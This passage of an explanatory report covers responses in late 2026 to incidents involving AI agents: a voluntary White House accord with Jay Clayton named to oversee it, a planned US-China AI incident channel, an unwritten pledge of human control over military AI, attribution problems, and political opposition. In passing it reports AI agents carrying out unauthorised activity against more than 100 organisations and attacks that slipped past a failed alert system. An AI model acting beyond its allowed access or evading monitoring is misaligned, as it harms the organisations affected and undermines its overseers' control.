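On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump had promised to appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.)

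The accord hasn't led Trump to support binding rules. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at a summit in China in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it". So a company that signed the accord and later stopped cooperating with its auditor would face little risk of government action, unless Trump or Congress changed course.

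The participants in Robot Insurgency had wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, and the US and Chinese governments have agreed to create something similar. In September, both promised to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks about risks and benefits, according to official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House wanted the next talks held by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

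In November, the United States and China were still creating their direct channel on AI. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, cites the official text of a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side would be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models. Seven weeks isn't long for such a project. The United States and the Soviet Union took about ten months after the Cuban missile crisis to open their hotline, even though they had just come close to nuclear war.

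The channel might not solve attribution. A country can report an incident only if it knows that its own model is responsible, and finding that out may take days. A government that had attacked on purpose could also blame a rogue AI, so the other side would want evidence such as server records before believing the message. Still, a quick denial backed by evidence could stop the kind of mobilisation that the RAND participants considered.

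After a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this. An unwritten promise may restrain both leaders while they remain on good terms, but officers designing weapons or planning a war can't look up what it requires.

### Did the incidents create lasting opposition?

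The most durable changes so far are technical. OpenAI now bars internet access during training, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Hugging Face has changed the alert system that failed to wake anyone in July. These defences should make the same methods harder for the next agent to use, and neither company has to keep persuading anyone to leave them in place.

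Political opposition is much less settled. In late November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people might lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But the training pauses had already ended, and the president opposed anything that would stifle the technology. Four months is too short to tell whether views like Ansari's will spread, particularly as none of the attacks is known to have killed anyone.

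People might organise much faster after an attack like the one in Los Angeles. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation, expects something like this with military AI. He told VOA that fatal mistakes will keep happening until a catastrophic one makes everybody reconsider, and that before then governments should work out how AI errors could start or prolong a war.
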